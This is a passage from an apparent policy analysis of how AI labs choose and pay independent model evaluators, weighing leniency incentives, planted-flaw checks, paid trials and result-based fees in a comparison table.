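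The lab does see which doubtful results the evaluator reports, how firmly it resists redactions, and whether it softens its wording when the lab objects. If the lab wants a favourable public report, it can use this record to rehire the most lenient evaluator, even if every contract pays a flat fee. Evaluators that hope for repeat business know this, so they have a reason to be lenient. Planted flaws help only if someone other than the lab keeps the results and has a say in renewing the contract, because otherwise the lab can still choose evaluators for their leniency rather than their skill.

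Newcomers have trouble starting a track record. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its outside testers. A year earlier, a member of SecureBio commented under *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* that the group wanted to test models for biological risks before release, but that without a government mandate, arranging this was up to each lab. Newcomers are not completely shut out, since Goodfire and Transluce were not on OpenAI's 2025 list but received places inside the company in 2026.

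New evaluators can also build a public record by testing models whose weights anyone can download, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen, though this won't show how they would handle a lab's secrets. Labs could reserve one trial a year for an organisation they have never hired. Labs may soon need more evaluators anyway because, according to MINT Research, an Illinois law will require the largest AI developers to commission independent audits every year from 2028.

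### Comparing the tools with a result-based fee

The dollar figures in this table come from the invented examples, and the result-based fee is one for finding a planted flaw.

| Tool | Cost | Speed | Danger to independence | Openness to new entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Perhaps months of work and a large fee for the evaluator; almost nothing for the lab | Immediate once a scheme exists | Low if labs don't control the certifier | Moderate: no record needed, but small evaluators feel the cost most |
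| Published methods | A few days of the lab's time | Days | Low | Good, because newcomers can publish work on open models |
| Paid trial | $50,000 per candidate | Weeks | Low on an old model, but the lab may pick the candidate it finds most agreeable | Good if the lab invites newcomers |
| Second evaluator | From a small shared sample to a second full fee, plus legal work for an enclave | As long as the shared work takes | Low if the lab doesn't choose both evaluators | Good if a newcomer does the second check |
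| Repeated dealings | Little extra, apart from planting flaws | A few jobs with planted flaws, possibly never without them | High if the lab alone decides on renewal | Poor |
| Result-based fee | $165,000 on top of a flat fee | Begins when evaluators accept or refuse | Low if separate from any public verdict, though auditors' rules would still forbid it | Mixed: no record needed, but evaluators need reserves |

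A paid trial is the closest substitute for a result-based fee. Both require cases with known answers, and both can reveal the quality of an evaluator nobody has hired before. Unlike a trial, a result-based fee may also deter evaluators that know they are bad from applying, so the lab doesn't have to use time and confidential cases to test them.
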